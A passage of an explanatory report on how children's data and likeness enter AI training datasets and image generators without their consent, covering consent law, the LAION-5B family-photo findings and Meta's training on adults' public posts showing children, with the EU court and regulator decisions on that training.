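# Protecting minors whose data and likeness enter AI systems before they can consent

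## How children's data and likeness reach AI systems, and who consents for them

Companies build AI systems that produce text, images or speech from very large collections of material people have made, and some of that material comes from children or shows them. A child may appear in a school's photo gallery, talk to a voice assistant, write essays in classroom software or sit for an advertising photographer. Developers can use these pictures, recordings and writing to build a system, and anyone with the right program can turn one photograph or short voice clip into new pictures or speech of the same child. An adult can in principle agree or refuse, but the law gives a child's own agreement little weight. A parent, or sometimes a school or company, decides instead, and often nobody does.

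Most of the relevant laws define a minor as anyone under 18, though some privacy laws protect only those under 13 or under 16. These laws cover both personal data and likeness. Personal data is any information about an identifiable person, such as an essay with a name on it or a voice recording. A likeness is a person's recognisable face or voice. A school portrait is both, so more than one law can apply to it.

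### Four routes

Much of the material is collected by web scraping, the use of automated tools to copy and store what is on public web pages. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, warns in its consultation draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that the people concerned are often unaware of it. For example, these tools may copy a school's sports day photos with the winners' names underneath. Schools do ask parents for permission to publish such photos. Furze (2026), in *Why We Opt Our Kids Out of Online Photos*, recalls 15 years of working in schools and sending out media consent forms at enrolment and at the start of every year. But parents give that consent to the school, and the company that copies the page never sees the form.

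*A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) traces the steps between a page like the school's and an AI system, using DataComp CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images. Its makers started with web snapshots from 2014 to 2022 held by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that archives the web. They extracted each image's address and descriptive text, downloaded the images, filtered out sexual and toxic material, removed duplicates, and published a table of addresses and captions. Users of the dataset run a script that downloads the images again. By default, the script blurs faces that a detection program found beforehand, but users can turn the blurring off, and Hong and colleagues estimate that the program missed at least 100 million images of real faces. LAION-5B, an earlier and similar collection, included family photographs of children.

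Hong and colleagues also distinguish the person in a picture from the person who uploaded it. A child in a school photograph is almost never the one who uploaded it. Website owners can post signals asking crawlers to stay away, but Lee, Hong and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Data Owners Say No?* that those who collect AI data do not fully respect them. Even when a signal is respected, it expresses only the wishes of whoever runs the site.

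Children also hand over data themselves when they use products that record it. *Children's Privacy*, from the American advocacy group EPIC, lists educational software, toys, games and social media, and notes that Google introduced its Gemini chatbot for children under 13 in 2025. A ten-year-old might paste a school essay into a chatbot and ask for help with the ending. Most major chatbots use consumer conversations for training by default, according to Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (2026). A company may have separate settings for children's accounts, but a child using a parent's login looks to the company like an adult customer.

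An adult may sign a release, which permits the use of a child's picture or recording, or a licence, which does the same on set terms, often for payment. 404 Media's *Google Contractor Pays Parents $50 to Scan Their Childrens' Faces* describes how the Canadian company TELUS, working for Google, offered parents $50 to film their children wearing props such as hats and sunglasses. The project terms listed eyelid shape, skin tone and "facial geometry" among the data. Google told 404 Media that the collection was part of its work on verifying users' ages. This arrangement improves on scraping because a known adult gives a known company permission for a stated purpose, but the payment goes to that adult.

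Finally, someone can upload a child's picture to an image generator. *Parents Are AI-Generating Pictures of Their Kids Instead of Paying for School Photos* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that parents have been giving ChatGPT photographs of their children as a cheap and easy alternative to school portraits. The uploader may not be a parent. In *Grandparents are turning kids' photos into AI art* (The News International, 2026), a mother describes relatives cheerfully sending her generated images of her toddlers aboard the Polar Express, with the children's faces subtly altered. The uploaded photograph can also become training material where the default that Barrett describes applies.

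### Training, generation and changing one's mind

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called weights, using a body of data. For an image model, a program takes a picture and its caption, measures the model's error on them, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with millions or billions of pictures. Once trained, the model works without the pictures. Generation happens later, when a user types a request or supplies a photograph and the trained model produces new text, images, sound or video.

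A model can generate a digital replica of a child from a single uploaded photograph, even if it was never trained on a picture of that child. A digital replica is a realistic computer-generated version of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. A child's picture can also be used in training without any recognisable trace of it ever appearing in the model's output, but a developer could not safely promise that outcome. Hong and colleagues cite work in which researchers gave image models captions from the training data and got back images almost identical to the originals.

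A parent may consent to a use of a child's photograph and later withdraw that consent, or the child may withdraw it years later. If the company holds the photograph as a file, its staff can delete it, including any backups. European law requires roughly this. According to the EDPB's guidelines on consent, a company must stop the processing that relied on consent and delete the data if it has no other legal ground for keeping them. Processing it lawfully carried out before the withdrawal remains lawful.

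A trained model does not contain a child's photograph as a separate file. Training on the photograph changed many weights by tiny amounts, and each later batch changed them again from their new values. No group of weights corresponds to the photograph, and reversing the original changes would not undo their influence on later ones. Addae, Rogachova and colleagues (2026), in *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*, describe the same difficulty in language models, where a user's data may be spread across the model's parameters instead of stored as separate records in a database.

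The sure remedy is to retrain the model without the photograph. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that withdrawing consent means little without complete retraining, which cost and time make impractical. They add that some effects may linger even after retraining. That seems too strong if a developer retrains from scratch on data that exclude the photograph, but it is hard to be sure that the data do exclude it. By the time Hong and colleagues wrote, people had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. If the school takes its page down, later users of the datasets will find a dead link, but everyone who already has the picture will keep it.

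The EDPB concedes in its draft on scraping that nobody can currently remove data easily from a trained model, according to National Law Review's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026). Researchers on machine unlearning are looking for a way to make a model behave as if it had never used certain data, with less computation than retraining.

### Why somebody else decides

Modern ideas of consent draw a good deal on medical ethics. Pistilli and Trevelin give the three conditions for consent: the person must be capable of deciding, have adequate information, and choose freely. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, according to the regulators' short guide, the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026).

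A four-year-old cannot meet the conditions for valid consent. A twelve-year-old can read a notice and press a button, but is badly placed to judge a use that may go on for decades. Adults also judge such uses poorly. In Pistilli and Trevelin's example, someone who provides a voice sample for one application cannot foresee everything that a system might later produce in that voice. Children face a further problem that better notices would not solve, because nobody can yet know what opinions, job and sense of privacy they will have as adults, when they will have to live with the result.

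Children's capacity to consent develops gradually, but most laws set a fixed age for it. Addae and colleagues explain that Canada's federal privacy law has no set threshold, so an organisation has to consider each child's maturity. This is fairer in principle, but it is hard for an online service to apply when it cannot see its users.

Below the age threshold, the law relies on proxy consent, which is permission that someone else gives for the child, usually a parent and sometimes a school. This is reasonable because someone has to decide, parents usually know the child best, and a ban on every use until 18 would stop a school from filming its own play. Proxy consent works less well when the parent gains from saying yes. TELUS offered its $50 to parents, and a generated portrait saves the family the price and bother of a photographer. Pride is another motive, as when grandparents hang the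 picture in the kitchen. These motives are ordinary and do not imply bad parenting, but any risk falls on the child, mostly later. Parents also do not always know what they are agreeing to, since Addae and colleagues point out that they often lack the information to understand how companies use their children's data.

### Three bodies of law

In most American states, a person under 18 can make a contract and cancel it before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards, a right called disaffirmance. The company has no matching right. Accepting an app's terms of service forms a contract, so disaffirmance matters for data that children hand over themselves, although American courts have not always let minors use it against online services. A parent's signature raises a separate question, because the child is then trying to get out of someone else's promise. The European Data Protection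 Board notes that European privacy law leaves such matters to each country's contract law.

The right of publicity is a person's legal control over commercial use of their name, face or voice. In the United States it is mainly a matter of state law, so its reach varies, and a parent ordinarily signs the release for a minor. The right works well when a company prints a child's face on a cereal box, since the family can ask who agreed to it. It is a poor fit for AI training, because a company sells nothing with one face among billions and no customer sees it. It fits AI generation better, because the output can show a child whom people recognise.

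Data protection law governs the collection, storage and use of information about identifiable people, whether or not anyone makes money from it. Under the GDPR, an organisation needs one of six legal grounds to process personal data. These include consent and "legitimate interests", which requires the organisation to weigh its purpose against the rights of the people concerned. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's note *Caught in the web*, the EDPB's draft effectively rules out consent for scraping, because scrapers have no relationship with the people in the data and cannot ask them at scale. Whether a scraper in Europe is acting lawfully may therefore not depend on a parent's permission. The GDPR's right to erasure also lets people have their personal data deleted in certain circumstances.

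The United States has no general federal law of this kind, but the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) of 1998 applies to online services that are aimed at children under 13 or that know they are collecting data from such a child. These services must get verifiable parental consent, which means taking reasonable steps to confirm that the permission came from the parent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, tightened the requirements in its *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025). A service now needs separate consent before it discloses a child's data to third parties for training AI. The FTC also proposed a written exception that would let schools authorise collection, but left it out of the rule, so its older guidance on schools still applies. The rule covers information that a service collects from a child, so it does not cover a photograph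 that a parent or grandparent posts.

| Age | Where it applies | What the law provides below that age |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | COPPA, United States | An online service needs verifiable parental consent before it collects, uses or discloses the child's data |
| 13 to 16, by country | GDPR, European Union (16 unless a country sets a lower age) | Where an online service relies on consent, a parent must give or authorise it |
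| 18 | Contract law and right of publicity, most US states | The minor can cancel most contracts; a parent signs releases |

Under federal law, a 15-year-old American can give an app personal data without a parent's consent, but is too young to be firmly bound by the app's terms. Congress has considered a bill to extend COPPA to older teenagers, and EPIC notes that many state laws already go beyond the federal act. The United Kingdom's version of the GDPR sets the age for consenting without a parent at 13, and the British regulator enforces it. In February 2026, according to the legal news site Mondaq, the regulator fined an online platform £14 million after finding that it had no lawful basis for processing the data of children under 13.

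The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published in September 2026, would add another age to the table by stopping children under 15 from opening their own accounts on certain social networks and video platforms. From 13, they could use a restricted "mini account" run through a parent's account, as Smalley reports in *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (2026). Neither the European Parliament nor the member states have yet agreed to the proposal. Because the age limit concerns accounts, a parent could still post a child's picture from their own account.

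### The protections

Lawmakers, courts and researchers have between them developed six protections for a child in this position, most of them older than generative AI.

- Parental consent: the company must ask a parent before it collects or uses the child's data or likeness.
- Court approval: a judge examines a contract made for the child, and may refuse it.
- Time limits: a permission lapses after a fixed number of years or at 18, whatever the document says.
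- The minor's power to cancel a contract, or disaffirmance.
- Deletion rights: these include the right to erasure and, at the far end, the model deletion order, by which a regulator or court makes a company destroy a model that it built on unlawfully obtained data.
- Re-consent at majority: someone asks the person at 18 whether a use authorised in childhood may go on, and stops it if the answer is no.

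The GDPR has a weaker form of re-consent. Once young people reach the age of digital consent, which is between 13 and 16 depending on the country, they can confirm, change or withdraw what a parent agreed to, and the company must tell them they can. If they do nothing, the EDPB explains, the parent's consent remains valid. Re-consent at majority instead requires the company, hospital or archive to contact them and ask for their consent. Designers of such a scheme must still decide what to do about people who have moved or never reply.

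## Family photographs in the LAION-5B image dataset

Most of the six protections depend on someone asking for permission, or at least on the family knowing which company has the child's data. Neither usually happens with web scraping. The best-documented case is LAION-5B, a public list of 5.85 billion image links with captions, which the German nonprofit LAION released in 2022. Hong and colleagues note that the makers of the image generators Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Google's Imagen all disclosed training them on parts of it.

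### Building the list

Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built LAION-5B from Common Crawl's archive of the web. They picked out images that came with alt-text, the short description that a website can attach to a picture for blind people's screen-reading software, and downloaded them using around 300 small cloud computers. They dropped very small images and very short captions and ran the rest through CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well a text matches an image. An English caption had to score at least 0.28 and any other caption 0.26. This step removed about 90% of some 50 billion images. As with CommonPool, LAION published only a table of the remaining images' addresses and captions, with automatic scores.

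CLIP scores how well a caption matches its image, so the filter favoured captions that describe what the image shows. "Two boys painting a mural at preschool" would score higher than a camera's file number. The team also ran filters meant to catch illegal material, including images of child sexual abuse, but did not remove ordinary photographs of children or check whether the people shown had agreed to be included.

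In the datasheet for *LAION-5B*, a standard questionnaire about a dataset's origins, the makers state that they notified none of the people concerned. They reason that website owners consented to crawling, since Common Crawl obeys each site's instructions to crawlers, but they concede that the people in a photograph might never have agreed to its upload. The University of Washington's research ethics office told them the work needed no review, because the data were public and the team did not intervene with the people shown. The makers advised using the dataset only for academic research, but released it under a licence that also permits commercial use.

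### The children Human Rights Watch found

In June 2024, Human Rights Watch (2024) reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children in the dataset, from at least ten states. In July, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024) reported another 190 of Australian children, from every state and territory. The photographs showed births, birthday cakes, school presentations and swimming carnivals, and some were years older than the dataset.

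The text attached to the photographs often revealed more than the faces did. One Brazilian picture shows a two-year-old girl touching the fingers of her newborn sister. The caption and the data embedded in the file gave both children's names and the exact location of the hospital where the baby was born. An Australian picture shows two boys, aged 3 and 4, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. Its caption gave their full names, ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. Human Rights Watch could not find this information anywhere else on the internet.

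Human Rights Watch found at least 170 photographs of Brazilian children after reviewing fewer than 0.0001% of the dataset's entries, or under 5,850. It did not explain how it chose the entries, but the search was presumably targeted, perhaps by place name or language. If the entries had been a random sample, the result would imply at least 170 million such photographs in the full dataset, not far short of Brazil's whole population. The search therefore shows that at least 170 of these photographs exist, but not what share of the dataset they make up. Human Rights Watch reasonably calls its own figures a likely undercount. Its *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024) put the count at 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children by September 2024.

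### Abuse material and the cleaned re-release

By then LAION had withdrawn the dataset for a different reason. *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023), a Stanford Internet Observatory report, had found many hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse among the linked pictures. Thiel mainly compared hashes (digital fingerprints) of the images with lists of known abuse material kept by child-protection organisations. This let the researchers find the images without looking at them.

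In August 2024 LAION (2024) released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, with 5.53 billion pairs. British and Canadian child-protection organisations had supplied about 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied more. LAION removed 2,236 matching links. It considers that number an upper limit on the known abuse material because many of the links were probably dead. Thiel had confirmed 1,008 as live. LAION also removed tens of millions of other entries that automatic filters had flagged as probably sexual.

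LAION removed the family photographs at the same time. It counted 399 links from Human Rights Watch and removed every match, although it judged that only some of the links exposed private information. Human Rights Watch, which counts 720 children, confirmed that the photographs it had reported were gone.

To find abuse material, LAION could check the whole dataset against lists of hashes that specialists had built up over years. Nobody keeps such a list for ordinary family photographs, so LAION removed only those that a charity had happened to find.

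### What a random sample shows

Hong and colleagues audited a random sample of CommonPool, LAION-5B's larger successor, so their results support estimates for the whole dataset. In April 2025 they downloaded 0.1% of its entries, or 12.8 million. They extracted any text inside the images and used software to search that text and the captions for names and identity numbers. Because the software raised many false alarms, they checked the flagged items by hand.

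Researchers found images of credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates. One image showed a child's passport, and another showed a child lying unconscious in a hospital bed, with the child's full name and medical condition in the caption. Such images often came from news articles and blogs, where a parent may well have agreed to the article. Cameras and phones also add hidden data to photographs, and about 102,000 images in the sample had location tags. When the team examined 5,000 of these, 28.6% gave an exact latitude and longitude.

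To test the dataset's face blurring, the researchers ran Amazon's face-detection software on 100,000 random images. In 1,445 of them, it found a face where the dataset's own detector had found none. The researchers checked each one and confirmed 854 real human faces, from which they estimated that the blurring misses at least 100 million images. Of the 854, 48 unmistakably showed a child under 13, which scales up to roughly six million images of young children. Most of the missed faces were small and hard to recognise. Amazon's software also tended to estimate younger ages for them than for the faces the dataset's detector caught. The researchers warn that such age estimates are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that the blurring may protect children less well than adults.

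### Refusals that do not reach the downloader

If a website owner's consent is to stand in for the consent of the people pictured, the owner's refusal should count too. Lee and colleagues examined the 50 web domains that supply the most images to the English-language portion of CommonPool. These domains supply about 45% of that portion, and about 60% of their images come from domains whose terms of service prohibit scraping.

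Sites can also list the crawlers they want to keep out in a file called robots.txt. Among images from sites whose file mentioned GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, 93% came from sites that blocked it completely. Only 3.9% came from sites that banned all crawlers. The script that people use to download CommonPool does not identify itself as an AI crawler, so a ban on GPTBot does not stop it. Many sites now also block Common Crawl's crawler. Lee and colleagues think these sites added the ban after Common Crawl had archived their pages, but the published list still links to their images.

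Each entry in these datasets gives the address of the image file but not of the page where the image appeared. Almost half of the images Lee and colleagues examined came from companies that store or deliver files for other websites. If a school keeps its photographs with such a company, a downloader who wants to respect the school's terms has no easy way to find out what they are.

### What removing a link does

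LAION's datasheet lists two remedies. A person can ask the website to delete the picture, or ask LAION to delete the link. Both require the family to know that the picture is in the dataset. LAION provided a search tool to check this, but Hong and colleagues report that it is no longer online.

If whoever posted the Perth photograph deletes it, the link stops working, but the caption with the boys' names, ages and preschool stays in the table. Hong and colleagues found that 21.4% of the links in their CommonPool sample no longer worked, though all the captions remained. The picture may also survive on another site that copied it.

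If LAION deletes an entry, the caption disappears from the new version, but the photograph stays online, where another crawler can collect it. People who downloaded older versions also still have the entry. LAION has urged them to switch to the new version or to delete from their copies whatever it no longer contains. This method is workable but voluntary, and LAION cannot tell who has complied.

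Deleting a picture's link from the dataset does not remove its influence on models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that developers stop distributing models trained on LAION-5B "where feasible", according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The company Runway later removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, but that did not affect copies people already had. Human Rights Watch also identifies a harm particular to some Australian families, since many First Nations peoples restrict the reproduction of photographs of the dead during mourning.

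LAION disputed that models trained on its dataset could reproduce personal data exactly. That denial was too broad, because the extraction experiments that Hong and colleagues cite recovered more than a thousand training images. That is a small number out of billions, so the odds that a model would reproduce any one child's photograph are low. For the Perth boys, the caption was a more immediate exposure than the risk of a model reproducing their photograph.

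Families know about these photographs only because LAION published its list. Human Rights Watch points out that AI companies' private datasets go unexamined, so parents cannot check them. But publication also led to more copies, whereas a company with a private dataset could at least delete a picture from every copy it held.

### The defence that the photographs were public

When the Stanford findings came out, LAION (2023) stressed that its datasets offer only links to content on the public web. In the datasheet, the team assumes that whatever it found "was intended to be shared freely". LAION also told Human Rights Watch that children and their guardians were responsible for taking the pictures down, which it called the most effective protection. Meta uses a similar idea when it trains on adults' public posts that show children.

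This argument has some merit. LAION hosted no copies of the photographs, and anyone with a photograph's web address could already see it. Deleting a photograph from the site where it was posted is also the only way to stop every future crawler from collecting it. Parents had posted many of the photographs, and the law allows parents to decide for their children.

Parents who post a photograph on a family blog choose to show it to the blog's readers, and few of them in 2012 could have had image generators in mind. Schools and portrait photographers hired by families also uploaded some of the photographs. Many of the pictures did not turn up in online searches. One came from a YouTube video of teenagers celebrating the end of their exams, which its maker had set to "unlisted" to keep it out of search results. Hong and colleagues draw on legal scholars who use the term "practical obscurity"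 for the partial privacy people have when information is technically accessible but scattered and hard to find. People lose that privacy when someone gathers the information in one place.

The defence is weakest for the newborn in Santa Catarina, who could not have published anything, and stronger for the teenagers who posted pictures of themselves.

Laws differ on whether they protect personal data that are already public. The GDPR does, though it relaxes its rules on sensitive data, such as health information, that people have themselves "manifestly made public". California's privacy law excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person made public or that appeared in widely distributed media. The first part of that exclusion should not cover a mother's blog post about her toddler, because the toddler did not make the information public, but the second might cover a newspaper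 photograph. Oregon treats all data about a known child under 13 as sensitive and requires a parent's consent. Hong and colleagues argue that this requirement still applies when data are scraped from a public website, but Oregon's law also has an exclusion for public information, so the outcome is uncertain.

Brazilian law already prohibits processing children's data without a guardian's consent, as the researcher behind the Human Rights Watch findings told Fortune (2024), yet the dataset still contained photographs of Brazilian children. Australia is drafting a Children's Online Privacy Code, and in July 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the government to include an explicit ban on scraping children's photographs for AI training. Such a ban would remove the argument about what counts as public, but to comply, a scraper would have to recognise which of its billions of pictures show children.

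### Filtering out children automatically

*A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (Kireev, Meier and colleagues, 2025) tested how well software can detect children in images. Two of the researchers labelled 10,000 captioned web images containing people by whether each seemed to show someone under 18, and disagreed on 63. Of the 10,000 images, 1,675 showed a child. The set included cartoons, statues and photographs in which no face was visible.

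| Method | Images of children found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the caption | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Amazon's software estimating age from faces | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Either of the two | 75.3% | 8.2% |

Even the combined method missed about 410 of the 1,675 images of children. Captions often do not mention a child, for example when children appear in a picture of a beached whale. The face software cannot work if the child is turned away or too far off, and it found no face in 15.5% of the images of children. Setting it to flag more adults as possible children raised the share of these images it caught to at most 84.5%, but it then wrongly flagged 72% of the other images.

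Some of the misses were drawings, which matter little for privacy, and newer image models would probably do better than this 2025 software. But the test used tidied captions, so captions taken straight from the web would help less. Some cases will stay hard for any software, because a 17-year-old and a 19-year-old can look the same.

A filter of this quality is still worth using. It would remove three in four images of children, along with about one in twelve of the other pictures of people. Kireev and colleagues paid about $12 to check 10,000 images. At that price, checking all of LAION-5B would cost around $7 million, too much for the unpaid volunteers who built it but affordable for a large AI company. The filter would still miss many pictures of children, so families would need a way to find and remove them. The developer would also have to download and analyse each child's photograph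 before rejecting it.

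## Meta's training on adults' public posts that show children

LAION scraped pictures of families without notifying them or letting them refuse. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has an account and an email address for every user, so it can tell people that it plans to train on their posts and let them refuse. But they refuse through their accounts, and most children in adults' photographs don't have one.

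### What Meta planned to use

In March 2024 Meta told the Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead privacy regulator in the EU, that it wanted to train its AI models on European adults' public posts. On 10 June it told the public that training would begin on 26 June. The models included Llama, a family that Meta released for other developers to download. Meta argued that the models needed European material to learn regional languages and customs.

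The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW took Meta to court in Cologne and has published the judgment online. According to the judgment, Meta planned to train on profile pictures, comments, activity in public groups, and public photos, videos and audio with their metadata. Meta excluded private messages between friends and family and the accounts of people under 18.

That age limit applies to the person who posted a picture, so it doesn't exclude pictures of children that adults post. Two-year-olds have no accounts, so every photograph of them on Instagram is on someone else's account. In September 2024, Melinda Claybaugh, a privacy director at Meta, confirmed to an Australian senator that the company would take public photos of his children from his account. The Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025) considered it obvious that training on adults' posts would include children's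 data, and thought the same of a kindergarten's page, since adults run it.

The limit does not reliably protect teenagers either. The law professor Pesch points out in *AI hot mess* that Meta does not effectively stop minors from opening adult accounts with a false age. Meta told users in an April 2025 email that it would use public information from accounts whose owners were at least 18, going back to the day they opened the account. That wording covers what a 19-year-old posted publicly at 14. Meta may also use private messages if anyone in the chat shares them with its AI, which one relative in a family chat can do without asking the others.

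### Brazil stops the training for two months

Meta's new privacy policy took effect in Brazil on 26 June 2024. On 2 July the country's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered the company to stop using personal data to train generative AI, and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it failed to comply. The ANPD objected that Meta had probably chosen the wrong legal ground, told users too little and made it too hard to refuse. It also objected that children's photos, videos and posts could be used in training without the safeguards Brazilian law requires.

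Brazil's data protection law requires any use of a child's data to be in the child's best interests. It also has a rule on parental consent, but the country's data protection authority decided in 2023 that companies may rely on other legal grounds as long as the child's best interests prevail. On paper, this is stricter than the European test described below, which requires a company to show only that the child's interests do not outweigh its own. It is hard to see how training a chatbot on a toddler's birthday pictures would meet the Brazilian standard.

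The authority lifted its order on 30 August, after Meta presented a compliance plan. Meta promised to notify users by email and in its apps, simplify the objection form, and let people without accounts object as well. It also agreed not to train on data from the accounts of under-18s until the authority had decided the main case, but this did not exclude pictures of children that parents posted from their own accounts.

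### Legitimate interest, consent and Article 8

In Europe, Meta relied on legitimate interests instead of consent as its legal basis. This basis allows a company to use people's data without asking first, though they have a right to object, whereas consent would rule out using the data of anyone who stays silent. Meta told the Schleswig-Holstein court that asking every user for consent would be disproportionate.

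The EU's Court of Justice has set three tests for a company that relies on legitimate interests. The company must pursue a legitimate interest, which can be commercial. It must need the data for that purpose, so it fails if a less intrusive method would work as well. The interests and rights of the people the data are about, called data subjects, must not outweigh the company's interest. Under the GDPR, they may outweigh it "in particular where the data subject is a child". A company must therefore give a child's interests more weight, but the clause does not specify how much more, and it does not forbid the use of children's data.

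Parental consent is covered by a separate provision, Article 8, which applies only when a company relies on consent and offers an online service directly to a child (Faisal, 2025, *Reforming Child Consent Under the GDPR*). If the child is below the national age limit, the company must make reasonable efforts to check that a parent has agreed. Meta relied on legitimate interests instead, so Article 8 did not apply. Even if Meta had relied on consent, the article would not have helped a toddler in a mother's photograph, because Meta was offering its service to the mother.

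According to one of the GDPR's recitals, which guide how courts read the regulation, children merit specific protection because they may be less aware of the risks. The recital mentions marketing, profiling and services offered directly to a child. Faisal notes that parents may infringe a child's privacy by posting too much. Article 8 cannot correct this because it relies on the parent to protect the child.

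### The pause and the restart in the European Union

The DPC raised concerns in June 2024, and the privacy group noyb filed complaints in 11 countries. Meta postponed the training. In September the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board for a formal opinion. In its December opinion, the board accepted that a developer could rely on legitimate interests to train a model, but only if the developer passed all three tests in the particular case.

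Meta then sent the Data Protection Commission (DPC) a revised plan, and the regulator recommended changes. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published on 21 May, lists Meta's responses: it sent clearer notices, gave users more time, improved the objection form, updated its risk assessments, and strengthened its filters and its de-identification (the removal of details that identify people). None of these measures deals specifically with children in adults' posts. The DPC did not prohibit the training, but it required Meta to report in October 2025 on how well the safeguards were working.

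Meta announced in April that training would begin on 27 May 2025. On 12 May the consumer association asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an urgent order to stop it. The Hamburg data protection commissioner, who supervises Meta's German office, said at the hearing that he planned his own urgent proceedings. The court ruled for Meta on 23 May, and the commissioner dropped his plan to keep the European position consistent.

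### How the Cologne court reasoned

In urgent proceedings, German courts examine a case only briefly, and a party has to show that its facts are more likely true than not. Under that standard, the court found that Meta passed all three tests.

The first was easy to settle. Meta wanted to offer a chatbot adapted to regional customs, and the court considered this a real and specific commercial interest.

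On the second, the association argued that Meta could train on anonymised or artificial data, or only on users' conversations with its AI. According to the law firm BDK Advokati's *German court takes pragmatic approach to GDPR*, the court accepted Meta's answer that these alternatives would produce an inferior product. The association also argued that Meta had to justify each individual item, but the court rejected this because no developer could meet such a condition. For children, it would have mattered more to ask the narrower question of whether the model would be noticeably worse without pictures of them.

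The court then weighed the consequences of the training and whether people could have expected it. It thought the consequences fairly mild, because anyone could already see the posts and find them through search engines, and because a model is not an archive. The judges acknowledged that a model could still memorise and reproduce some personal data, and that developers have only limited means of deleting it afterwards. They found that users could expect this use only for posts made since 26 June 2024, the original start date. For older posts the court still ruled for Meta, because users could object or make their posts private.

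The court acknowledged that this reason does not work for people who appear in someone else's account. It noted that adults, schools and kindergartens post sensitive data about minors, especially photographs, and said it had taken the protection of minors into account. But it decided the matter for these people as a group, including children. It held that the intrusion was slight, that Meta's safeguards reduced it further and that specific harm was unlikely. Against this, it gave great weight to Meta's interest in training, partly because the EU's AI Act aims to make Europe a leader in trustworthy AI.

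One reason to think harm unlikely was that a model will probably never exactly reproduce a detail that appears only once in a huge body of training data. That is plausible for a child in one birthday photograph, but less so for a child whose parents have posted the same name and face every day for years, because repetition makes memorisation more likely.

Pesch severely criticises the ruling, arguing that the court neglected people who cannot object and assessed the risks without knowing enough about the models. Pesch also reports that the judges had leaned towards the opposite decision at the hearing. That account comes from two people who attended, one of whom was involved on the association's side. Judges are also free to change their minds after a hearing.

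### Sensitive data and the second German case

The GDPR bans the use of sensitive data unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interests are not among the exceptions. One exception covers data that people have manifestly made public themselves, but the Cologne court accepted that it does not cover a user's post about someone else. If a mother writes about her son's leukaemia on a public page, for example, he has not made that information public himself.

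The court nevertheless let Meta use such data. It reasoned that the ban applies only once the person concerned asks Meta to remove the data, at least where the company is not looking for sensitive information. It borrowed this reasoning from a Court of Justice ruling that let search engines respond to requests instead of checking every page in advance. One weakness of the comparison is that people can search for their own name and find the page they object to, but they cannot search a training dataset. To request removal, the son in the example would have to know about the post and guess that Meta had used it. The Cologne judges thought that the Court of Justice might have to settle the question in a full trial.

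A Dutch foundation, SOMI, brought a second case, in Schleswig-Holstein, in June 2025. The judges thought Meta was very probably breaking the rules on sensitive data about people who have no account, and that no weighing of interests could justify this. They also doubted Meta's de-identification because they expected that others could partly or wholly reverse it. But SOMI lost because the court found that the matter was not urgent. SOMI had known of the plan since April and applied only on 27 June, a month after training began. The court's remarks on children and sensitive data therefore did not decide the case.

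heise online's *Urgent decision* reports that the Cologne ruling is final in the urgent proceedings, though a full trial remains possible. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to state that AI developers may rely on legitimate interests. The proposal keeps the clause on children and gives people an unconditional right to object. It would also allow some sensitive data to remain in training if the developer had tried to keep it out. That exception would largely replace the Cologne court's argument about requests.

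### An opt-out for the account holder

The main objection to Meta's arrangement is that only the account holder can opt out. A girl may appear on her mother's Instagram, her grandfather's Facebook page and her kindergarten's page. If her mother objects, Meta leaves out the mother's posts, but the grandfather has to object separately. Meta offers institutions no opt-out, so the kindergarten would have to stop showing the pictures publicly. If the girl opens an account at 18 and objects, her objection covers only what she has posted herself. Meta tells users that it may still use information about them in other people's public posts.

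Meta defends the training by saying that it uses only data adults have made public and removes identifying details first. Mondaq gives addresses and number plates as examples. Meta also says the model is extremely unlikely to reveal private people's data, but it accepts that its process does not make the data fully anonymous. It told the Cologne court that when it next trained a model, it would leave out data people had removed, so that the data's influence would fade. Copies of earlier Llama models that people have already downloaded do not change.

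The regulators mostly offer practical advice. The Hamburg Data Protection Commissioner's *Meta starts AI training with personal data (english version)* (2025) suggests asking the account holder to object, or requesting deletion of the picture. The office also points to a separate form for data that Meta collected from the public internet or licensed from other companies. People without accounts can use this form, but it requires more detail and supporting documents. The DPC advises users to check their privacy settings.

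This advice works when a parent wants a grandfather to take down a picture. It does not help children whose own parents posted the pictures and see no problem with them. Article 21 of the GDPR gives the right to object to the person the data are about, whether or not that person has an account. A company that receives an objection must stop using the data unless it has compelling reasons to continue. A 16-year-old could write to Meta about photographs on a parent's page, but would have to find the photographs and explain the objection, and Meta's standard form does not cover such photographs.

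Meta could spare children this work by trying to leave their pictures out of its training data. In a test by Kireev and colleagues, a combination of caption and face software caught three in four images of children, and Meta knows more than a scraper about who posted a picture. A safeguard doesn't have to be perfect to count under the balancing test, so the regulators could reasonably have asked for this filtering before the restart.

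### Erasure, and whether the model contains the child's data

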